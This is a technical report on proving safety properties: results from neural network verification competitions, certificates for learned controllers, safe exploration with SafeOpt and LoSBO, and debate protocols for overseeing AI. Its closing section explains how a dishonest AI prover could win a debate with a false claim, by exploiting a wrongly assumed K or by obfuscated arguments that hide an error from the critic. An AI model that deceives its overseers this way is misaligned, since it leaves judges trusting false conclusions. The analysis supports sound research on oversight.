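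NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual problems are much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the thirteen competing tools answered all 100 correctly.

### What current verifiers can settle

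VNN-COMP gives every tool the same networks, properties and time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 edition had 11 teams and 24 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

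Branching accounts for much of this. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then tried bound propagation without branching, settled 1,551 problems. On a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
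| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Photo classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |

The number of neurons that could be either on or off is a better guide to a problem's difficulty than the number of parameters. Some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons fixed on or off. One benchmark deliberately makes problems harder by rewriting a network into an equivalent one with more undecided neurons.

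Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are hard to verify even when they are tiny. The benchmark uses simplified transformers, with fewer layers and attention heads and a simpler substitute for one standard component, and it lets each colour value change by only one level out of 255. α,β-CROWN still failed to resolve 77 of the 200 problems. Language models have billions of parameters, so exact verification of a whole model is far beyond current methods.

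These rates are for harder inputs than usual, because the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude problems that a simple method could already prove. Results on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify are more representative. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, and on 14% for the worst of the six networks.

Verification does not require the network to be continuous. One benchmark contains traffic-sign classifiers built from sign functions, which jump from −1 to 1 and so have no Lipschitz bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 36 of the benchmark's 45 problems, all by finding counterexamples. No tool proved any of the classifiers robust.

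A verdict of "proved" is also only as reliable as the solver. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out most of the problems with counterexamples, so a faulty tool that approved everything would have scored just as well. On another benchmark, which contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, the organizers penalized the tool NeuralSAT for eight answers and α,β-CROWN for one. The competition's runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties and settled 3,108 problems. Its developers had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. The organizers eventually want every solver to output, along with its verdict, a proof that a separate program can check.

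Rounding can invalidate Lipschitz certificates, and it can also make it hard to tell whether a property has been proved or refuted. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. Now the input must obey its limits exactly. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool keeps its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof.

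### Quantities that must fall

All of these results concern a single pass through a network. A controller's output changes the machine, and the machine's new state becomes the controller's next input. A command that is harmless now can lead to a state from which no later command can prevent a crash. For this reason, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) argues that checking the network alone cannot establish the safety of the whole loop. Tools that follow every possible path forward do cover the loop, but usually for only a few seconds of operation.

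A Lyapunov function gives a guarantee without a time limit. It assigns each state x a number V(x) that is zero at the target, is positive elsewhere, and decreases with every step. The total energy of a pendulum with friction behaves roughly this way. If the machine starts with V below 5 and every unsafe state has V of at least 5, it can never become unsafe. The proof has to check only one step from each state.

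Random disturbances complicate this, because a gust of wind can push V up even when the controller works well. A supermartingale is a quantity whose average does not rise from one step to the next, although individual steps can go either way. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use one to prove that a machine reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ. Their starting point is a non-negative function V that meets three conditions:

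- V(x) ≤ 1 at every possible starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), the average value of V after one step is lower than V(x) by at least some fixed ε > 0.

With ρ = 0.99, V must rise from at most 1 to at least 100 before the machine can become unsafe. The probability of this is at most 1%, because a higher probability would push the average of V above 1, and that average starts at no more than 1 and never rises. V also cannot keep falling by ε forever, because it is never negative, so the machine must eventually reach the target.

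Badings and colleagues represent V as a second neural network. One program trains this network together with the controller, and another tries to prove that it meets the conditions. When the proof fails, the states that caused the failure become new training examples.

### From grid points to every state

The third condition must hold at infinitely many states, so the verifier checks a grid and uses a Lipschitz bound to cover the states between grid points. Let the controller, the machine's dynamics and V have Lipschitz bounds L_π, L_f and L_V. Suppose two states are a distance r apart and receive the same random disturbance.

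1. The controller's actions differ by at most L_π · r.
2. The next states differ by at most L_f times the combined change in state and action, which is L_f(1 + L_π) · r.
3. The values of V at the next states differ by at most L_V · L_f(1 + L_π) · r, and at the present states by at most L_V · r.

The average fall in V therefore has the Lipschitz bound

L = L_V · (L_f(1 + L_π) + 1).

If L_V = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 3, then L = 10. If V falls by 0.01 more than required at every grid point, the condition also holds at every state within 0.01/10 = 0.001 of a grid point. When distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate, the grid points can be 0.002 apart, or 500 along each side of a unit cube. The grid then has 500² = 250,000 points in two dimensions and 500⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁰, in four. At a million checks per second, checking every point takes a quarter of a second in two dimensions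 and about 17 hours in four.

Halving L cuts the number of points by a factor of 4 in two dimensions and 16 in four. High safety targets raise L. For ρ = 0.999999, V must rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, which makes it extremely steep. Badings and colleagues instead train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which needs to rise only from 0 to about 13.8. In one of their examples with ρ = 0.9999, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. They also bound the two networks' Lipschitz constants more tightly.

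Local refinement saves further work by using a fine grid only where needed. The verifier starts with large cells. When a cell fails, the verifier checks whether the condition is false at the grid point itself. If it is, no finer grid can help, and the point goes back to the training program. Otherwise, the verifier divides the cell, choosing the new size according to how badly the check failed.

If the slack in the example above were 0.01 in only 1% of the cube and 0.1 everywhere else, a grid with points 0.02 apart would be enough for the other 99%. In two dimensions, that grid takes 2,500 points and refining the difficult 1% takes another 2,500, instead of 250,000 in total. In four dimensions, the total drops by a factor of about a hundred, from 6 × 10¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁸, but it still grows steeply with dimension.

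Using refinement, logarithmic certificates and the tighter bounds, Badings and colleagues verified all four of their two-dimensional tasks at a probability of 99.9999%, in average times between 42 and 175 seconds. Without logarithmic certificates or the tighter bounds, the method took 721 seconds to reach 80% on a pendulum and failed to reach 90% within the half-hour limit. In three dimensions, the full method reached 99.9999% on one task in about 454 seconds. On a planar robot, it reached 99.99% in about 400 seconds but failed at 99.9999%. Verification of a four-dimensional task succeeded in only 5 of 10 runs, at probabilities of up to 99.99% and within 90 minutes.

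Branch-and-bound can sometimes replace the grid. The 80 drone problems in VNN-COMP have six state variables, so a uniform grid with 500 points per side would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points. α,β-CROWN settled all 80, proving that the Lyapunov conditions held in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. This was possible because the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The proofs apply to this network and don't cover any difference between it and a real drone.

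### Impacts, switching and unknown dynamics

L_V and L_π are bounds computed from the known weights of two networks, V and the controller. L_f describes the machine, and engineers can derive it if they know the equations of motion and those equations are smooth. Badings and colleagues assume that the dynamics are smooth, but many machines do not satisfy this assumption.

Impacts are a simple example. A ball hits the floor at 5 metres per second and rebounds at 4. Two such balls start a tenth of a millimetre apart, and at the end of a time step one has just bounced while the other is still falling. Their velocities now differ by 9 metres per second, so L_f must be at least 90,000. Starting them closer together raises this figure without limit, so no finite L_f is valid. The same problem arises each time a walking robot's foot touches the ground.

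Switching has the same effect. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees will heat at 19.99 degrees but not at 20.01. The controller can also cause the jump. The aircraft networks in VNN-COMP score five possible advisories and issue the one with the lowest score, so their output jumps as a classifier's label does, and no finite L_π is valid.

A jump does not by itself make a machine dangerous. The ball, for example, still loses energy when it bounces. A verifier that accounts for the jump just fails to produce a proof. The danger arises when engineers take L_f from the smooth part of the motion and overlook the jump, because the verifier may then approve a controller based on a false bound.

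The same risk arises when nobody has reliable equations for the dynamics, because L_f is then an assumed bound and even the average fall in V at a grid point is only an estimate. If the assumed L_f is too small, V might be rising between two grid points even though every grid point passed its check.

### Proofs that allow for jumps

When engineers know where a jump occurs, they can divide the states along it. For the thermostat, the verifier checks cells below 20 degrees using the dynamics with the heating on, cells above using the dynamics with it off, and cells that straddle the boundary using both. It then needs a Lipschitz bound only for the smooth behaviour within each mode. If a worn sensor makes the switching point uncertain by half a degree, the verifier can apply both checks throughout that band.

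Teuber and colleagues avoid the grid and the Lipschitz bound. They describe the machine as a hybrid program, which combines differential equations for continuous motion with discrete steps such as choices and sudden changes of value. To prove that a program with a choice between two branches is safe, one must prove each branch safe. Nothing has to be smooth across the jump from one to the other. The method has three steps:

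1. Prove that a control envelope is safe. The envelope is a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, and the proof shows that any controller which obeys it stays safe forever.
2. Turn the envelope into a formula that relates the machine's current state to the permitted actions.
3. Use a network verifier to prove that the network chooses a permitted action in every state the envelope's proof covers.

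The running example is a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, the rear car is closing at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes a decision every half second. Braking to the front car's speed uses 10²/(2 · 5) = 10 metres of the gap. If the gap is 14 metres, the car can still brake safely, but coasting for half a second would use 5 metres and leave only 9. The envelope therefore permits braking and forbids coasting. At 16 metres it permits both, and the network can choose whichever is more comfortable or economical.

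The formula in step 2 contains the square of the speed, while standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that replaces the squared term with linear approximations, then runs an exact check on any region where the approximation suggests a violation. They applied it to cruise control, steering and a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. For the collision system, they proved that some scenarios remain safe indefinitely. In unsafe scenarios, the tool listed every region of states in which the network broke the rules.

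This removes the need for smoothness across jumps, but the guarantee then depends on a correct model of the machine, including every jump. Someone also has to find the envelope and prove it, although published proofs exist for some systems, including aircraft collision avoidance. An error in the model can be as dangerous as a false Lipschitz bound. If worn brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop rather than 10. At a gap of 11 metres, the car would be safe according to the proof but would crash even if the network braked immediately.

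## Safe exploration with Gaussian processes and RKHS norms

When engineers have no reliable equations for a machine, they have to learn about it by running it, and a bad choice of settings can break it. Safe exploration means searching for good settings without trying a dangerous one. The best-known algorithm for this is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015. Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune quadrotors, walking robots and deep brain stimulation. Its safety proof requires an upper bound on the RKHS norm of an unknown function.

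### Kernels, Gaussian processes and the norm

Let f(x) be the machine's safety score at setting x. The kernel k(x, x′), which relates the scores at two settings, is formally a symmetric function for which

Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0

for any finite list of settings xᵢ and any numbers αᵢ. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ controls how far apart two settings can be and still have similar scores.

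A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite list of settings have a joint normal distribution. SafeOpt starts with a mean of zero and uses k(x, x′) as the covariance between the values at x and x′. After some tests with readings y, the updated mean and variance are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the tested settings, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each tested setting, and λ is the assumed noise variance. The mean μ is the prediction. The standard deviation σ is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them.

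The kernel also defines the RKHS norm. If f is a weighted sum of kernel functions, f = Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), then

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The full RKHS consists of these sums and their limits. With ℓ = 0.5, a function that equals 0.5 at two settings 0.12 apart can have a norm as low as 0.50, but one that drops from 0.5 to −0.5 between them has a norm of at least 4.2. Bounding the norm limits a function's slope as well as its size. For the squared exponential kernel, ‖f‖/ℓ is a Lipschitz bound, so a norm of at most 1 with ℓ = 0.5 gives L = 2.

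### Where the norm bound enters the confidence band

SafeOpt surrounds its prediction with a confidence band,

μ(x) ± β · σ(x).

The safety proof needs a band that contains f at every setting and after every test. Choosing β = 2 does not guarantee this. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean, but that figure applies to one setting at a time, and only if f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, whereas a real machine has one fixed f.

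The RKHS norm supplies such a band. If the readings have no noise, the gap between f(x) and μ(x) is at most ‖f‖ · σ(x). Noise adds a second term. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a result from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which leads to

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper bound on ‖f‖, R limits the spread of the measurement errors, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. If B and R are valid, the band contains f everywhere and at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Engineers can often estimate R from their sensors, and the software can calculate the rest of the second term, but B must come from another source.

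### One expansion by hand

The machine from the start of the report must score at least 0.5, and it scored 0.9 at the setting x₀. Let B = 1, ℓ = 0.5, L = 2 and λ = R = δ = 0.01.

1. **Initial safe set.** The engineers must supply at least one setting that they already know is safe. Here it is x₀, and the first test reads 0.9.
2. **Confidence band.** At x₀ the formulas give μ = 0.891 and σ = 0.0995. The noise term is 0.372, so β = 1.372 and the band is 0.891 ± 0.137. Its lower limit is 0.755.
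3. **Expansion.** SafeOpt adds every setting that the Lipschitz bound certifies from this lower limit. The condition 0.755 − 2d ≥ 0.5 holds up to a distance d of 0.127.
4. **Next query.** Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best one and settings whose score, if it lay at the top of the band, would certify new settings. It tests the candidate with the widest band, which in this case lies at the edge of the safe set.
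5. **Repeat.** Suppose a test at x₀ + 0.12 reads 0.80. The updated lower limit there is 0.68, and the safe set now extends to 0.209 from x₀ on that side.

SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting as long as the band and L are valid. If B is too small, the band is too narrow and its lower limit may lie above the true score, so the third step can add unsafe settings.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) introduced a popular variant that removes L and relies on the band alone for safety, accepting any setting where the band's lower limit is above the threshold. In the example, this variant reaches about 0.125 after the first test, almost as far as the original.

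SafeOpt can also waste tests. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt expands the safe set in every direction, including those already known to be worse than the best setting found.

### How often a false band causes violations

To measure the effect of a bad band, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a true norm of 10. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with 20 tests per run. They gave every version the correct kernel and a valid Lipschitz bound calculated from the function itself. The versions that use B had an accepted failure rate δ of 1%.

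| Version | Runs with violations, worst function | Runs with violations, all functions | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 2,862 of 10,000 | 3.95% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 1,338 of 10,000 | 0.859% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 0 | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
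| LoSBO | 0 | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Performance is 0% if the final choice only just meets the safety threshold and 100% if it reaches the function's maximum. LoSBO, the researchers' alternative, does not use the RKHS norm to ensure safety.

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was still below the nominal 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and the worst function's rate was more than 13 times the nominal rate. An engineer with only one machine cannot tell in advance whether it will behave like the average function or the worst one.

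SafeOpt had no violations in a million runs with the correct norm. In a separate test of the β = 2 band, the true function left the band somewhere in an average of 27% of datasets. That rate is far higher than the 3.95% of runs with violations because an error in the band causes a violation only if it leads SafeOpt to test an unsafe setting.

According to the tutorial *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), most practical applications still fix β at a constant such as 2 or 3. The tutorial accepts that this often invalidates the theory but notes that it can still produce usefully cautious behaviour. That defence is reasonable when a failed test means an afternoon of repairs, but much weaker when the first failure could injure someone, because the engineers cannot then adjust β by trial and error.

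### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

An engineer may know that one turn of a valve changes a temperature by at most three degrees. This Lipschitz bound means the same thing whichever software the engineer uses, whereas the RKHS norm depends on the kernel as well as the machine. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norm of the same sine wave under three kernels from the widely used Matérn family as about 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7.

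Mathematicians have many exact formulas for the norm. For some kernels, it is a weighted total of the function's frequencies, with more weight on high frequencies. None of the formulas that Fiedler and colleagues reviewed turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound, except in trivial cases. Some require the function's exact values, which the engineers don't have.

Choosing a huge B for safety can prevent SafeOpt from exploring at all. In the worked example, raising B from 1 to 5 lowers the band's lower limit at x₀ from 0.755 to 0.357, which is below the threshold of 0.5 even though the machine has just scored 0.9 there. A second reading of 0.9 there would raise the limit to 0.516, but that certifies only settings within 0.008 of x₀. SafeOpt searches a grid of settings, so it still couldn't move unless the grid spacing were 0.008 or less. In the experiments, setting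 B to twice the correct norm raised the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68%.

A value of B that is correct for one kernel can be too small if the wrong kernel is used. With ℓ = 0.5, the drop from 0.5 to −0.5 over a distance of 0.12 needed a norm of at least 4.2. With ℓ = 2 it needs at least 16.7, so a bound of 5 could hold for the first kernel but not for the second. Some functions with a finite norm under the shorter length scale have an infinite norm under the longer one, so no B is valid for them.

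Fiedler and colleagues tested this by giving SafeOpt the true norm but a length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the average cannot exceed the worst case, but either would be far above the nominal 1%. The problem has also appeared in applications. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* cites 2019 work by Wischnewski and colleagues that reported safety violations caused by badly chosen model settings.

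### Estimating the norm from data

Measurements give only a lower bound on the norm. If we ignore noise, the reading of 0.9 in the worked example shows that the norm is at least 0.9, and the second reading raises this bound to 0.95. As with a Lipschitz bound, more measurements cannot rule out a much larger value, so any upper bound needs an additional assumption.

*PACSBO* generates random functions that fit the measurements, averages their norms, and adds a margin for sampling error. The result is a valid bound, with a chosen probability, if the average norm of such random functions is at least as large as the true norm, but the measurements cannot confirm that it is.

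In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues replaced the average with a ranking. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data and sorts them by norm. It can discard almost 80 of the largest norms and use the largest remaining one as B. If the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the others, it is unlikely to be among the largest few. With the settings used in the experiments, the proof gives, with 99% confidence, a safety probability of about 89%.

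In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice. The algorithm then tuned controllers for six simulated robots and vehicles without a violation, while SafeOpt with a small guessed norm repeatedly failed, for example by crashing a lunar lander. The algorithm also safely improved a real pendulum controller over 30 iterations.

The weak assumption is that the machine's function and the random functions come from the same distribution. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution of real machines. They deliberately varied their random functions, with norms of up to 500, but a machine with one sudden failure point may not resemble any of them. The 200 test functions were also random sums of kernel functions, so they resembled the functions used for the estimate much more closely than a real machine might.

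Wenzel and colleagues have a better theoretical basis for their estimate. They fit functions to increasingly dense grids of measurements, record how the norm of the fit rises, and extrapolate to an infinitely dense grid. They prove how fast the remaining error must eventually shrink for sufficiently smooth functions, but with finitely many points the extrapolation is still partly heuristic. In one of their tests, the version meant to give an upper bound returned 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880.

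That error is tiny, but the method needs many noise-free measurements (it used up to 513 points for one setting and 6,561 for two) and assumes that all of them are safe. These conditions can hold when engineers want to copy a slow software controller that they can evaluate without running the machine, but not when they are searching for which settings are safe.

### LoSBO and its proof

LoSBO stands for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. Let h be the safety threshold and E a bound on the size of any measurement error. After a test at x₁ reads y₁, LoSBO adds every setting x with

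y₁ − E − L · d(x₁, x) ≥ h.

The safety proof is short.

1. Every setting in the initial safe set is safe by assumption, so the first test is safe.
2. The reading y₁ exceeds the true score f(x₁) by at most E, so f(x₁) ≥ y₁ − E.
3. The score can fall by at most L · d(x₁, x) between x₁ and x, so f(x) ≥ y₁ − E − L · d(x₁, x).
4. If LoSBO added x, the right-hand side is at least h, and x is safe. The same argument applies after every later test, so LoSBO never tests an unsafe setting.

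The proof does not use the kernel, the norm or β. If L and E are valid, safety is certain rather than highly probable. A Hölder condition could replace the Lipschitz bound, as could any other known limit on how far the score can fall over a given distance.

In the worked example with E = 0.01, the first test certifies settings out to (0.9 − 0.01 − 0.5)/2 = 0.195, compared with 0.127 for SafeOpt. LoSBO also found better settings in the experiments than SafeOpt did with the correct norm. But there is no proof that LoSBO will explore well, and its inventors suspect it would get stuck on some unusual functions.

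The noise bound E is restrictive because normally distributed errors have no upper limit. If engineers set E to three standard deviations, a search with 20 tests has a 2.7% chance of producing at least one reading that is too high by more than E. A faulty sensor could also produce an error larger than E. Such an error does not always lead to an unsafe test, but the guarantee no longer applies.

E also affects false alarms. If errors can reach 0.01 and a setting's true score is 0.5, the machine is safe, but the reading could be 0.49, which would trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore doubled E in their experiments, which made the safe set slightly smaller.

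### Learning L requires tests that are already safe

Engineers can discuss L in physical terms, but it is still an assumed bound. The researchers calculated L from functions they already knew, so the experiments could not test how well anyone would choose it.

Measuring the slope during the search can give too small an L, because the search is allowed to visit only safe settings. Suppose the score falls by 1 per unit of distance near x₀, and by 8 per unit once the distance exceeds 0.1. Tests close to x₀ show a slope of 1, so a cautious engineer adds 10% and uses L = 1.1. After the reading of 0.9, LoSBO would certify settings out to a distance of about 0.35, where the true score is about −1.2.

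Real machines can behave this way, because stability often ends abruptly. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its error by a constant a at every step. With a = 0.9999, an error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. The score is steepest near the boundary that the algorithm must not cross, so measurements from the safe side can badly underestimate L. Norm estimates have the same problem, because the random functions only have to match the data at tested points.

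The bound therefore has to come from outside the search, for example from physics or simulation. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* also suggests sensitivity analysis, and engineers may be able to test an expendable copy of the machine. A bound from a simulator may be too low, because the real machine's response can be steeper than the simulated one. Engineers can also add a backup controller that takes over when a test starts to go wrong, although they then need to show that it can always recover.

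### Use with neural networks

Recent work extends these methods but still needs prior assumptions. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety at every iteration, given stated assumptions and an initial safe set. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies norm bounds to a machine's dynamics and assumes the kernel and B are known. It argues that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without such prior knowledge.

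Some work on safe exploration uses deep networks, but its guarantees are limited. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a barrier function, which separates safe states from unsafe ones, and assumes this function has a bounded RKHS norm. If the kernel is too simple to represent the true barrier, the guarantee applies only to the best approximation the kernel allows. Safety violations also occurred during training, when the optimization problem that selects a safe action had no solution.

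Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues also used neural networks, as the control policies for their six simulated machines. They first trained the policies by ordinary reinforcement learning in a setting where failures did no harm, then changed the simulated conditions and used their algorithm to learn a fixed correction to each policy's output. For the largest task, a four-legged robot, the correction consisted of eight numbers. The guarantee covered the choice of those numbers, not changes to the network's weights.

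No published work appears to apply these guarantees to a large language model. One obstacle is again the number of variables. Fiedler and colleagues describe grid-based versions of SafeOpt as impractical for more than about three variables. Local searches and a variant of LoSBO that needs no grid can handle more, but not the billions of weights in a language model. An engineer could still use LoSBO to tune one or two controls of such a model, such as how strongly a safety intervention alters its internal states. This would require a numerical safety score and a justified limit on how fast that score can change with each control.

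## Stability assumptions in debate between AI systems

A language model can produce a contract, a program or a research plan that is too long for a person to check in full. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI system look for mistakes while a human judge decides which system is right. The judge has to examine only the disputed points. Some guarantees for this kind of debate assume smoothness, meaning that slight shifts in the individual judgements behind a conclusion can move it only by a limited amount.

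### Checking one step of a long argument

Suppose an argument consists of a million small steps. One AI system, the prover, writes out the result of every step. The other, the critic, points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest critic can point to it. A dishonest critic has no error to point to if every step is right.

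*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of the debate the judge has to read. If the argument is a logical circuit with s gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. For about a million gates, that is 23 bits: 20 to locate the disputed gate and three for its claimed output and two inputs. This result needs no smoothness assumption, because every step has one right answer.

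Many human judgements have no single correct answer. For example, 75% of reviewers might say that a study has a serious flaw. In their earlier paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat a judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. The correct result of a step is then a probability, which the prover can misstate slightly. An error of 0.001 is hard to detect in one step, but a thousand such errors can reverse a conclusion.

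### The K-Lipschitz condition

Doubly-efficient debate gets its name because both the honest debater and the judge need only a limited amount of computation. Let O(z) be the probability that a person answers yes to question z, and let P_O(x) be the probability that a plan M reaches the conclusion "yes" on input x when people answer according to O. The plan is K-Lipschitz at O if, for any other set of judgements O′,

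max over x of |P_O(x) − P_O′(x)| ≤ K · max over z of |O(z) − O′(z)|.

The input to the smooth function is the whole table of judgement probabilities, and the distance between two tables is the largest difference in any single entry. The debate then runs as follows:

1. At each step, the prover states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. The prover and the critic each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two, drops any whole-number part and records a "yes" if the result is no larger than the stated probability. Neither side can bias the outcome if the other picks its number at random.
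3. The critic can stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability. The judge then puts that one question to many people. The prover loses if the share who say yes is too far from the stated probability, and otherwise wins.
4. If the critic never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The prover might exclude one study and state a 75% probability that a person would find it seriously flawed. If the critic objects, the judge needs opinions only about that study.

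Their theorem covers plans that reach "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the claim is true and below 1/3 when it is false. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the other side does, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The number of human answers needed grows as K², because each probability has to be accurate to about 1/K to keep the conclusion accurate, and halving a sampling error takes four times as many samples.

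Asking people about all T steps would take T answers, so debate saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. The plan is written down, unlike the dynamics of an unknown machine, so one can sometimes calculate K from the plan's logic. K is never more than about T, but a debate that used that bound would take much more human effort than checking every step.

### Conjunctions and majorities

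Suppose a contract is sound only if all 1,000 of its clauses are sound, and people approve each clause with probability 1. If that probability falls to 0.9999 for every clause, the probability that the whole contract passes falls to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. A change of 0.0001 in each clause's probability changes the contract's probability by about 0.095, roughly 950 times as much. For smaller changes the ratio approaches 1,000, so K is about 1,000, or about T, and K² is about a million.

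Now suppose the conclusion depends on a majority of the answers to T separate questions, and 90% of people would say yes to each. The conclusion is in serious doubt only if that share falls to around 50%, a shift of 0.4. K therefore stays below 1/0.4 = 2.5, however many questions there are. If opinion on every question is almost evenly split, K is about 0.8√T, and the saving disappears.

The published protocol requires many human answers even when K is small. It sets d = 150K and samples 192d² ln 100 human answers when the critic disputes a step, or about 19.9 million for K = 1. Debate would then save effort only for arguments with more than about 20 million steps. A tighter statistical formula would reduce the number of answers only to roughly 2 million, because the proof still requires the judge's estimate to be within 1/1,200 of the true share.

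These constants are convenient for the proof and are not estimates of what a practical debate would require. The *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* checks the protocol's correctness in the proof language Lean. It uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt.

### How a false K lets a false claim win

The proof relies on K for false claims as well as true ones, so the protocol can be unsafe if the judge assumes too small a K. Suppose the judge assumes K = 1 for an argument in which all 1,000 steps must hold. The protocol then tolerates an error of up to 1/600 in each stated probability.

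If each of 1,000 steps has a true probability of 0.9985, the conclusion holds with probability 0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%, so the prover should lose. But the prover states a probability of 1 at every step. Each error is only 0.0015, so if the critic objects, the judge will almost certainly side with the prover. If the critic stays silent, every step is recorded as a "yes" and the prover wins with a false claim.

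### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate also requires the prover to write out the entire argument in steps that people could check. For a large software project, that would mean documenting why every piece of code works. Recursive debate avoids this by having the prover split a claim into a few subclaims. The critic chooses one to challenge, and the prover splits that one in the same way. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

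In 2020, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described what is now called the obfuscated arguments problem, a weakness of this approach. A dishonest prover can split an easy question into hard ones, so that both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it.

Suppose a prover claims that a large number x is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer is publicly known. The prover divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. This is false for exactly one interval, and the critic would have to factor x to know which one. A critic who guesses one of ten intervals in each of six rounds would succeed about once in a million debates.

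### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the second system, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim and no longer has to find the mistake. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. Each round compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the one implied by its new probabilities for the subclaims, and the last round compares its probability with human judgement. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses otherwise.

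In the factoring example, suppose the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten intervals, and the estimator gives each one a 10% chance. The prover picks an interval and says that 10% is too high. Nine times out of ten, the factor is not in that interval and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten, it is, and the prover loses 0.9. The prover's average gain is zero, even though the estimator has no information about where the factor is.

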